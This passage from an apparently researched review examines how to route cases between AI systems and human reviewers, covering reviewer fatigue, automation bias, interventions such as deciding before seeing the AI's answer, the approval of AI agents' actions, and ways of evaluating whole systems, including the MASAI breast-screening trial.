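In these simulations, reviewers tire as time passes, regardless of what the router does. But in a busy system, the router creates much of the workload, so how it routes one case changes the outcome for others.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that the usual theory lets an algorithm defer a case for a fixed cost and receive the human answer at once. On a real platform, the numbers of new posts and available reviewers vary, and posts have to wait. Each post added to the queue can delay decisions on the others, which may include harmful posts that are still online. It can also slow the algorithm's learning, because the reviewers' decisions it learns from arrive late. A fixed cost per review can't account for these effects, because an extra review can cause much more delay when the queue is full than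 when it is nearly empty.

One way to save reviewers' time is to ask them about only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the assessment of scientific papers into ten aspects, had a language model rate them all, and added human ratings for a selected few. On about 3,400 conference submissions, they could predict the final review scores about as well with 20% to 30% of the human ratings as with all of them. However, they treated the human ratings as the truth, so the result doesn't show how reviewers would respond to being asked about only some aspects of a paper.

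*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that allows for the fatigue it causes. The router counts the cases it has sent to the reviewer in the current session. The simulated reviewer improves slightly over the first few cases and then gets worse as the count rises, while cases that the AI decides cause no fatigue. The router learns by trial and error to maximise correct decisions over the whole session. The designer also limits the share of cases sent to people, for instance to between 55% and 65%, and training applies a growing penalty when the router goes outside that range.

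A router trained this way may give an early case to the AI, even though the reviewer would do better on it, so that the reviewer is fresher later. The researchers compared it with four existing methods on photographs in 100 categories. The table shows accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, with the same fatigue pattern in training and testing.

| Simulated reviewer | Best existing method | Router that counts workload |
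|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Normal fatigue | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Rapid fatigue | 67.4% | 72.4% |

The advantage is small when reviewers hardly tire. Planning ahead seems to account for much of the gain. When the researchers gave an existing method a memory of the session but didn't train it to plan, it improved when few cases went to the reviewer and got worse when many did.

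The simulated fatigue is severe, with accuracy in the rapid version falling from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues used a published curve in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. Their router still did better than the others, but the reviewer was again simulated, and the images were of colon tissue rather than mammograms. The simulation also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that reviewers don't recover during a session, so allowing for breaks would presumably change the best policy.

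### A worked example

The cost of overloading reviewers is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose an AI ranks 1,000 cases from least to most certain, and its accuracy on case $n$ is

$$0.5 + 0.0005\,n$$

It is therefore barely better than a coin toss on the first case and always right on the last. The router sends the first $n$ cases to reviewers, who work faster and less carefully the more they receive. Their accuracy on every routed case is

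$$0.95 - 0.0002\,n$$

A designer who tested the reviewers on a handful of cases would find them 95% accurate. If the designer treated that figure as fixed, the router would send them every case on which the AI is less than 95% accurate, or the first 900 cases. But the reviewers' accuracy falls to 77% when they have 900 cases to judge.

A more careful designer might allow for this decline and keep sending cases until the reviewers are no better than the AI on the next one:

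$$0.95 - 0.0002\,n = 0.5 + 0.0005\,n$$

This gives about 643 cases. It seems like the natural place to stop, since each case goes to whoever is more likely to get it right at that workload. But it ignores the harm that each new case does to those already in the queue. Adding one case lowers the reviewers' accuracy by 0.0002 on each of the other $n$ cases, a total loss of $0.0002\,n$ correct answers. The router should stop when the gain on the new case no longer covers that loss:

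$$(0.95 - 0.0002\,n) - (0.5 + 0.0005\,n) = 0.0002\,n$$

Solving this gives 500 cases.

| Cases sent to reviewers | Reviewers' accuracy | Reviewers right | AI right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| 500 | 85.0% | 425 | 438 | 863 |
| 643 | 82.1% | 528 | 325 | 853 |
| 900 | 77.0% | 693 | 98 | 791 |
| 1,000 | 75.0% | 750 | 0 | 750 |

At the best point, reviewers are right 85% of the time, and the AI would be right on 75% of the next cases. Sending one more case to review would therefore gain about 0.1 correct answers on that case, but it would lose about as much across the other 500. This loss works like the review cost $c$ in the first section, with a value here of 0.1, except that it rises with every case the router sends.

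Even a rough estimate of how quickly accuracy falls with workload is worth having. Sending 400 or 600 cases instead of the best number, 500, would lose only four or five correct answers, while relying on the 95% figure loses more than 70. The straight lines are a simplification. Real reviewers might cope well up to some number of cases and then decline sharply, in which case sending too many would do much more damage than sending too few.

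## Which changes to the review work reduce errors?

Designers can also change how reviewers work without changing the routing rule. Most measures researchers have tried change when reviewers see the AI's answer, how the AI words it, or what feedback reviewers get. The results are mixed, and several measures reduce one kind of error but increase another.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

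Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer should reduce commission errors, because reviewers who see the answer first may anchor on it and stop looking for themselves. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and pushes people to think a case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation and gives checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" as examples.

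Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test online and analysed the answers of 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. In some designs, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. In the forcing designs, they saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, clicking a button to request it, or waiting 30 seconds.

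When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. But the forcing design hardly changed their overall accuracy at picking the ingredient.

| Design | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | about 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | about 67% | 27% | 57% |

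The approximate figures are calculated from the others, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. They suggest that forcing made people less willing to follow the AI in general. Accuracy rose by 19 points where the AI was wrong and fell by about 5 where it was right. The two changes nearly cancel in overall accuracy because the AI was right on three times as many meals as it was wrong.

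On these figures, forcing would raise accuracy in a review queue if the AI were right on fewer than about 79% of the cases. If it were right on 60%, as in the invented queue from the second section, the gain would be four or five percentage points. This assumes that people would react to harder cases in the same way.

Deciding first did no better than the other two forcing designs, so having time to think of an answer may matter more than writing one down. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others.

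### The heart-sound trial

A more recent trial with medical professionals is less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy with each set of ten sounds, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. The other half saw the AI's answer first.

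Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer gave no overall benefit. In the last block, participants who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that 13-point gap could be chance. Across all four blocks, the two groups' accuracy changed differently as the AI got worse, but not in the direction the researchers had predicted.

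The people who decided first must have abandoned many correct answers. Their accuracy before they saw the AI's answer did not reliably change across the blocks, but their confidence in those answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted their own judgment when they should have doubted the AI, which had a reported accuracy of 96%. Deciding first could even encourage this, because it makes every disagreement with the AI obvious. When asked about the experiment afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system.

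The last block was an extreme test because the AI was wrong every time and the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a sign that the system was malfunctioning. The second and third blocks look more like a review queue in which the AI is right about half the time and reviewers have heard only about its excellent overall score. In those blocks too, participants did worse with the AI than the decide-first group did before seeing its answers.

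Forcing helped with meals but not with heart sounds, perhaps because the meal AI's mistakes were easier to spot. The meal AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a participant who compared the list with the photograph could see that one was missing. The heart-sound AI gave only a verdict, and someone unsure about a faint murmur may still be unsure after listening again. If so, deciding first will help least with ambiguous cases, which a confidence-based router sends to people most often. But the experiments also differed in many other ways, including the participants and how often the AI was wrong.

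Other tests also had conflicting results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who first made their own decision about a classroom scenario were less likely to be misled. They could compare the AI's suggestion with their own plan and their reason for it. The paper also warns that people may become committed to their first answer and reject good advice, in which case deciding first would cause under-reliance.

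Reviewers probably take a little longer when they decide before seeing the AI's answer. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a trial in which clinicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 seconds when the AI did, though the difference could be due to chance. In the same trial, the researchers instructed the AI to analyse each case independently, but *From Tool to Teammate* reports signs that the clinician's answer influenced it. An AI that copies the reviewer's first answer will seem to confirm that answer. A router avoids this problem if it stores its prediction when it routes the case and shows the reviewer that prediction.

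### Seeding the queue with known cases

To reduce misses that happen because positives are rare, which deciding first does not address, a designer can mix cases with known answers into the queue and tell reviewers afterwards whether they got them right. If the known cases contain a higher share of positives than the rest of the queue, reviewers see positives more often and should become more willing to report them.

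Epping and colleagues tested this in their contest on a medical labelling app, where 290 people looked for cancerous white blood cells. They set the share of cancerous cells among the images that came with feedback at 20% for some participants and 50% for others. Among the remaining images, the share was 20% for everyone. They also had some participants answer yes or no and others give a probability that the cell was cancerous.

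With 50% positives in the feedback, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms, so their errors were split more evenly between the two kinds. That is not always an improvement. Suppose that at 20% prevalence, the miss rate falls by ten percentage points and the false-alarm rate rises by ten. Among 100 cells, people then find two more of the 20 cancerous ones but wrongly report eight more of the 80 healthy ones. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be true in cancer screening but may not be in content moderation.

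The experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the prizes. Participants competed for prizes of up to $30, and their ranking depended only on the images with known answers. A participant in the 50% group therefore had a financial reason to treat positives as common, even if they suspected that positives were rarer among the other images. An employer who introduced the same feedback without the prizes might see a smaller effect.

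Seeding also takes reviewers' time. In this contest, a third of the judgments went to images that experts had already labelled. The known cases need to resemble the rest of the queue. If a designer seeds a queue of ambiguous images with textbook examples, reviewers will get encouraging feedback that is a poor measure of how well they judge the ambiguous ones.

### Correcting probability judgments

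When reviewers give probabilities, a designer can correct them statistically without asking reviewers to change anything. Epping and colleagues used the formula

$$\text{corrected odds} = e^{\beta} \times (\text{original odds})^{\alpha}$$

The odds here are the odds that the cell is cancerous, so a judgment of 20% means original odds of 0.25. In the correction, $\alpha$ controls how far judgments are spread apart, and $\beta$ raises or lowers them all. The researchers chose the two values that best matched the answers on images with feedback, then applied the correction to the other images. With the invented values $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 2.25$, a judgment of 36% becomes 75%, while a judgment of 10% stays close to 10%.

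They first corrected each person's judgments separately. Then they averaged nine people's corrected judgments for each image and corrected the average as well. These are the results for participants who had 20% positives in their feedback:

| Label | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people's yes-or-no answers combined | 28% | below 3% |
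| Average of nine corrected people | about 55% | below 3% |
| The same average, corrected again | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting each person's judgments made misses much more common. When only a fifth of cells are cancerous, a cell that looks doubtful to one person is usually healthy, so an accurate probability of cancer is below 50% and the system records it as negative. The researchers add that the individual corrections were unstable because each person judged few images with known answers.

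The second correction worked because the averages were too low. Among images with an average between about 29% and 43%, roughly three quarters were cancerous. This is what one would expect if different people noticed different things. Suppose three people independently say 36% when the prevalence is 20%. The prevalence alone gives odds of 0.25, and each judgment multiplies those odds by 2.25, so together they imply

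$$0.25 \times 2.25^3 \approx 2.85$$

or a probability of 74%. The average is still 36%, because averaging ignores the fact that three people independently found the cell more suspicious than usual.

In a queue of 1,000 cells with 200 cancerous ones, the corrected average would miss about 18, compared with 56 for the combined yes-or-no answers, and would add at most 24 false alarms. Neural networks trained on the corrected labels also missed fewer cancerous cells than networks trained on the other labels from this feedback condition. The corrected average produced the largest improvement of any measure in this section, but the result in the table took nine judgments per image, and many review queues have only one reviewer per case. The nearest equivalent for those queues is correcting the single reviewer's judgment, which increased misses.

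Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known cases. One is for measuring performance and should have the same prevalence as the real stream, while the other is for feedback and can have whatever mix best counters people's bias.

### Changing what the AI announces

The wording of an AI's message can also affect errors. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) ran four experiments in which students searched 300 mammograms for cancer. The AI gave its verdict in a line of text beside each image. The researchers had digitally added a cancer to 30 of the images. The AI flagged 20 of these 30 and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

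| Participants | Message when the AI suspected cancer | Message otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | "Cancer Present" | none |
| 39 | "Cancer Likely" | none |
| 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Participants missed the fewest cancers when the AI displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. False alarms were about equally common in all four experiments.

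The evidence for showing nothing on unsuspicious images is stronger than the evidence for the definite wording. People missed more cancers when every image carried a message, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Patterson and Kunar had expected this result, because a reader who sees no verdict has more reason to search the whole image than one who reads "Cancer Absent". Leaving out the message therefore targets omission errors, though it can't eliminate them. Overall, people still missed more of the cancers that the AI had not flagged than of those it had flagged.

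The definite wording made no reliable difference to misses on average across the experiments. It led participants to follow the AI more closely, so they missed fewer of the 20 cancers the AI flagged but more of the ten it didn't. In one experiment, the AI showed "Cancer Likely" on the images it flagged and nothing on the others, and participants missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. The researchers can't explain this result, which may have made the definite wording look better by comparison.

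Another reason for caution about announcing "Cancer Present" is that radiologists might start to ignore it. The message was wrong for 90 of the AI's 110 flags. Participants had little chance to find this out because they got no feedback during the main task, but radiologists who followed up their patients would soon learn it. In Agarwal and colleagues' calculation for fact-checkers, described in the previous section, exaggerated estimates similarly stopped helping once people understood what they meant.

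None of the four experiments included a group without AI messages, so they compare the messages with each other but can't show that any of them is better than hiding the AI's verdict. The readers were also students, and one image in ten showed cancer, far more than in real screening.

### Explanations

An explanation can make a wrong AI answer more convincing, even though it is meant to reduce commission errors by helping reviewers spot bad reasons. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation right away found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without the AI. It's unclear whether the explanation contributed to this gap, because no group saw the suggestion alone.

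The strongest evidence for explanations comes from tasks where they make the AI's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with a total of 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch. An explanation that points to a broken bone may make checking easier, because the reader can look there and see whether it is broken, but one that attributes a diagnosis to the overall texture of an image probably doesn't.

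Explanations can also make reviewers more accurate without improving their judgment. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which non-experts assessed whether moles were cancerous. Every kind of explanation made them more accurate, but largely because they tended to defer to the AI. Explanations written by a language model were especially persuasive.

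Deference of this kind helps only where the AI is more accurate than the person. A persuasive explanation could therefore do well in a test on a random sample of moles and still do harm in a queue of moles that the AI is less accurate on. Designers should test explanations on routed cases and look separately at those where the AI was wrong.

### Warnings and training

Warning reviewers that an automated aid can be wrong takes almost no effort, and some evidence suggests that it helps. Patterson and Kunar cite a 2023 study by Kunar and Watson in which people relied less on an automated aid for reading mammograms when the researchers described it as more fallible. But some effects are hard to prevent with instructions. In the same study, marks drawn on the image still attracted people's attention after the researchers had told them to ignore the marks.

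A warning may also make reviewers reject right answers, which would be a mistake if the AI is more accurate than they are even on the cases in the queue. Telling reviewers how often the AI is right on the cases they receive would be more useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among potential ways to reduce automation bias. Participants in the heart-sound trial had a precise figure for the AI's accuracy, but it was for a different set of recordings and was far too high for most of the ones they heard.

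Training takes more time, and the evidence for it is no more consistent. Most of the trials in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* concern mistakes in clinical reasoning that didn't involve AI. In one, mental health professionals who had learned about common errors of judgment made fewer mistakes on written cases designed to provoke those errors. In another, training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. Both trials used artificial cases, so even the positive result may not carry over to ordinary work.

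The West Point cadets discussed in the third section were less likely than the public to adopt wrong advice, but they also started out much better at the task. Training reviewers to judge cases better on their own may protect them more than teaching them about bias, because someone who can tell a tumour from harmless tissue has a reason to overrule the AI. None of these studies compared the two kinds of training.

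### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or sending messages. Many perform most steps on their own and ask a person to approve the rest. This is also a form of routing, in which the approval requests are the reviewer's queue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which they call approval fatigue, and that people who rarely do the underlying work lose the skill they need to judge it.

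Their paper is a position paper. It draws on research into older kinds of automation and proposes a long list of remedies, but it doesn't test them on people who supervise agents. Some of the proposals change the moment of decision:

- People record their own view before they see what the agent recommends.
- The agent stops before a consequential step until someone explicitly verifies it, and may offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.
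- The agent completes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together.
- Software checks whatever doesn't need human judgment, so that people see fewer requests.

The first of these is the measure that failed in the heart-sound trial. It could work better for agents if people can easily check a proposed action, but an agent's plan may be long and technical. Presenting changes as a group reduces interruptions and shows how they fit together, but people see them only after the agent has made them, so this suits edits to a draft better than payments or file deletions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says people cannot approve every action, and recommends matching the amount of oversight to an action's risk and how easily it can be reversed.

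Other proposals call for employers to monitor the reviewers. An employer could plant known errors in the agent's output and give a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. It could also watch for signs of inattention, such as faster reviews with an unchanged approval rate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can wait before clicking.

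Planted errors also give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's miss rate. A reviewer who misses 4 of 20 has a measured rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. As in Epping and colleagues' contest, the planted cases would also make errors seem more common than they are. That might keep reviewers alert, but it could also cause false alarms, and reviewers may catch planted errors more often than they would catch real ones if none were planted.

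Mitchell and colleagues also propose changing how the work is organised, with measures such as compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They would separate the reviewer's role from that of anyone who benefits from an approval, and drop targets that reward speed. These measures have an advantage over training people to monitor themselves, because they don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. They require more staff time, and it is unknown how much they would reduce errors in approving agents' actions.

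Some people object that reviewers will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks someone to authorise one step in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect approval to be harder, but people could still get better at it.

This argument also raises a problem for the Singapore recommendation that agents with a good record should need fewer approvals. If the record consists of approvals from inattentive reviewers, an agent can be given more freedom because nobody noticed its mistakes. The record would need to come from checks that don't depend on those approvals.

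### Matching measures to errors

The ratings in the last column show how well the evidence supports each measure for reviewers of routed cases. Most of these experiments did not test such reviewers.

| Measure | Error it targets | What it can make worse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Commission errors | Rejection of right advice, time per case | Mixed: fewer wrong agreements with meals, no benefit with heart sounds |
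| Known cases with many positives, plus feedback | Misses when positives are rare | False alarms, time spent on known cases | Moderate: one field experiment, one task |
| Correcting the average of several people's probabilities | Misses when positives are rare | False alarms, slightly | Moderate: large effect in the same experiment, with nine judgments per image |
| Correcting one person's probabilities | Inaccurate probabilities | Misses | Evidence against it as a remedy for misses |
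| AI messages only on suspicious cases | Omission errors | Misses of cases the AI doesn't flag | Weak to moderate: student readers, no group without AI messages |
| Explanations | Commission errors | Trust in wrong answers | Mixed: useful mainly when they make checking easy |
| Warnings that the AI is fallible | Commission and omission errors | Rejection of right advice | Weak: some benefit in a laboratory study |
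| Training about bias | Errors of judgment in general | Little known | Mixed, mostly from studies without AI |
| Mitchell and colleagues' proposals for agents | Careless approvals, loss of skill | Surveillance, staff time, delays | Untested as remedies for agent approvals |

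## How should the whole system be tested?

The experiments in the previous section changed one part of the review at a time. Before launching a routed system, an operator also needs to know how the AI, the router and the reviewers perform together on all cases. Methods for testing this range from recalculating old results to randomising real patients, and the cheaper ones rely on stronger assumptions about how reviewers behave. Researchers have used nearly all of these methods in breast screening, which makes it a good example.

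### Simulation from stored decisions

A simulation combines decisions that people have already made with the AI's output on the same cases. In the GEMINI study, two people read each woman's mammogram in the usual way while an AI tool ran in the background. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* uses results from 10,889 women in one British region to compare 17 workflows, most of them simulated.

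In the workflow with the largest reduction in reading, the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first. A second person reads the exam only if the AI and the first reader disagree. This would have cut reading by 44% and missed one of the 106 cancers that routine screening found. In a more cautious version, the AI replaces the second reader only when both it and the first reader decide against recalling the woman. That would have cut reading by 37% and missed none of the 106 cancers.

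These figures depend on the assumption that readers would have made the same decisions in the new workflow. But the first readers knew that a colleague would also read the exam, and they might be more or less careful if they expected an AI to be the other reader. The second readers would see mainly disagreements. The paper acknowledges that it couldn't fully assess such changes and that it assumes a lighter workload wouldn't affect performance. Jabbour and colleagues tested a similar assumption with their hospital clinicians, who left more illnesses untreated when the AI withheld predictions than when they had no AI.

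Even if readers did behave the same way, one miss among 106 cancers gives only an imprecise estimate of the share missed, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 5%. The comparison also leaves out cancers that routine screening missed, because the women's three-year follow-up wasn't complete.

Simulation is still useful for eliminating bad designs. It can compare 17 workflows on the same women, whereas a randomised trial can usually test only one or two. In many fields there is little other evidence. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found 11 studies of AI systems that sort normal from abnormal chest X-rays, and only two followed new patients as they arrived. The larger of the two was by the review's first author.

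### How many more cancers would the system miss?

A simulation can include an explicit guess about how reviewers will behave. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* does this for a system that clears low-risk mammograms without a human reading them. The researchers used 114,229 past exams from one American institution, 864 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. An AI model, Mirai, gave each exam a risk score.

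The calculation starts with $N$, the number of cancers that the AI would clear but radiologists had found in ordinary practice. Cancers that both would miss don't count against the system, since the women would be no worse off. On the other side is $U$, the number of cancers in the queue that radiologists had missed. They may find some of these if they have fewer exams to read and a higher share of them show cancer. If they find a share $g$, then

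$$\text{additional missed cancers} = N - g\,U$$

At a threshold of 0.05, the AI would clear 36% of exams. Those exams include 49 cancers, but radiologists had missed 19 of them, so $N$ is 30. Radiologists had also missed 129 cancers in the queue. If they now found 30% of those, or about 39, the system would miss nine fewer cancers than ordinary practice. The 30% is hypothetical, and the researchers say nobody knows the true figure.

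The paper's counts also show how large $g$ would have to be for the system to break even, which is $N$ divided by $U$.

| Threshold | Exams cleared | $N$ | $U$ | Share of $U$ needed to break even | Unnecessary recalls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% | 1,345 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% | 2,444 |
| 0.10 | 56% | 75 | 100 | 75% | 4,109 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | impossible | 5,803 |

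A threshold of 0.20 gives the best balance of sensitivity and specificity by a standard statistical measure. But at that threshold, the system would miss 75 more cancers than ordinary practice even if radiologists found every cancer in the queue. The last column is the number of healthy women whom radiologists had recalled and the AI would clear. Radiologists might offset some of this reduction in unnecessary recalls by recalling more healthy women from the queue.

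The formula has no term for cancers that radiologists used to find but would now miss, for instance because the AI's verdict misled them. At the 0.05 threshold, the queue contains 686 cancers that radiologists had found. If they now missed 2% of these, that would add about 14 missed cancers, and the net result would change from nine fewer missed cancers to five more. The case for this threshold therefore depends on small changes in radiologists' behaviour that can't be measured from stored decisions.

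### Live reviewers on routed cases

An experiment can measure those changes by giving real reviewers the cases that a router would send them. The photograph-labelling experiment described in the fourth section is a good model, because its three groups allowed the effect of changed behaviour to be separated from that of selection.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, combined stored decisions with live ones. They had mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres and knew which women developed cancer over roughly the next three years. The first reader's decision came from the records, and an AI replaced the second reader. When the two readings disagreed, a pair drawn from 22 live readers made the final decision, a step called arbitration. At one centre, the pairs also reviewed cases where both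 readings favoured recall.

The table shows the share of cancers flagged for recall, grouped by when the women were originally diagnosed. Before arbitration, a cancer counts as flagged if either reader flagged it.

| | One reader and AI: before arbitration | After | Two readers: before arbitration | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Diagnosed before the next screening | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
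| Found at the next screening | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Healthy women not recalled | 88.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 96.5% |

A simulation that counted every correct AI flag as a detected cancer would have predicted much earlier diagnosis for many women. In the live arbitration, readers rejected most of those early warnings, along with many false alarms. Most of the AI's apparent advantage was lost, and the final results were about as good as those of two human readers.

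Some of the rejections were reasonable even though the women had cancer. Arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, and the researchers knew where the tumour was in 84 of them. In 36 of those 84, the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked there and found healthy tissue had no reason to agree with the AI, and a simulation shouldn't count these flags as detections just because the women turned out to have cancer.

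Experiments like this assume that people judge cases in a study as they would at work. That assumption failed badly in the American mammography study described in the fifth section, where radiologists missed far more cancers in their normal work than in the laboratory. The readers in London knew that their decisions wouldn't affect any patient. Warren and colleagues' first readers couldn't respond to the AI at all, because their decisions came from the records.

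### Cases on either side of the threshold

Once a system is running, its threshold provides a natural experiment. Suppose a router sends people every case where the AI is less than 80% confident. Cases at 79% and 81% are probably very similar, but a person decides the first and the AI the second. Comparing them comes close to running an experiment that randomly assigns similar cases to a person or the AI. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) applies this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to deferral.

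If $s$ is the AI's confidence and $t$ the threshold, the effect of sending a case at the threshold to a person is

$$\lim_{s \to t^-} P(\text{correct} \mid s) \;-\; \lim_{s \to t^+} P(\text{correct} \mid s)$$

The first term is the reviewers' accuracy as confidence approaches the threshold from below, and the second is the AI's accuracy as confidence approaches the threshold from above.

Suppose an operator samples 400 cases from just below the threshold and 400 from just above it. If the reviewers are right on 86% of their cases and the AI is right on 81% of its cases, people seem to do five points better near the threshold, and the operator should consider sending them slightly more cases. But even with 800 cases, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to ten points. The operator also needs to know the correct answers for both groups, which requires auditing the cases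 the AI cleared.

The comparison assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the threshold. It would mislead if staff could see the scores and moved worrying cases into the queue by hand. It also applies only near the threshold, so a five-point advantage at 80% is weak evidence about cases where the AI is 55% or 99% confident. Finally, it measures reviewers under their current workload, and they could become less accurate on the whole queue if the operator moved the threshold to send them many more cases.

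Palomba and colleagues also consider systems that store the AI's answers on the cases it defers. Once the right answers are known, the operator can then compare the AI with the reviewer on every deferred case, without relying on the threshold. Every routed system should probably store those answers, since doing so costs almost nothing. But the comparison can't show how the reviewers would have done without the AI, because it includes only their decisions inside the system.

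### Randomising the whole workflow

A randomised trial assigns cases to the new workflow or the old one by chance and compares the outcomes. The comparison is valid however people react to the AI, because the outcomes include the effects of their reactions. The best example is MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned in the first section. Its AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each exam that scored 9 or below, and two read each exam that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam.

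*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection, recalls and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

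| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported workflow found 29% more cancers than standard double reading, with 44% fewer readings. Recalls were 8% more common, a difference that could be due to chance, and nearly all the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. On these measures, the AI-supported workflow was clearly better.

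The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's main aim was to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, and it narrowly did. It didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. These cancers are rare, so even 100,000 women were too few to tell whether it does.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, for a total of 420 compared with 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the rest presumably reflects cancers in the control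 group that had not yet been found. Some of these will be found at the next screening, and others might never have caused symptoms. The researchers plan to examine the next screening round, which should show how much was gained by finding such cancers earlier.

### What MASAI can't separate

MASAI's result supports the workflow as a whole. The AI changed how many people read each exam. It also showed radiologists its risk score and, on exams that scored 8 or more, marks on suspicious regions. Radiologists had fewer exams to read as well. Any of these changes could have affected how carefully they looked and how willing they were to recall a woman. The result shows that the combined effect was beneficial, but it doesn't rule out automation bias. Radiologists might have missed some cancers because they followed wrong low scores, while the marks helped them find a larger number of others.

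In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto quotes the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, as saying that her team is studying how the AI influenced the radiologists. They are running the same AI on the control group's exams so that they can compare the two groups separately on low-risk and high-risk exams. This should help a good deal, because two people read the high-risk exams in both groups, so a difference there can't come from the number of readers. It would have to come from the scores, the marks or something else about working with the AI. On the low-risk exams, the AI group had one reader who saw a low score and the control group had two who saw no score, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of having one fewer reader.

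To separate them fully, a trial could randomise the parts independently:

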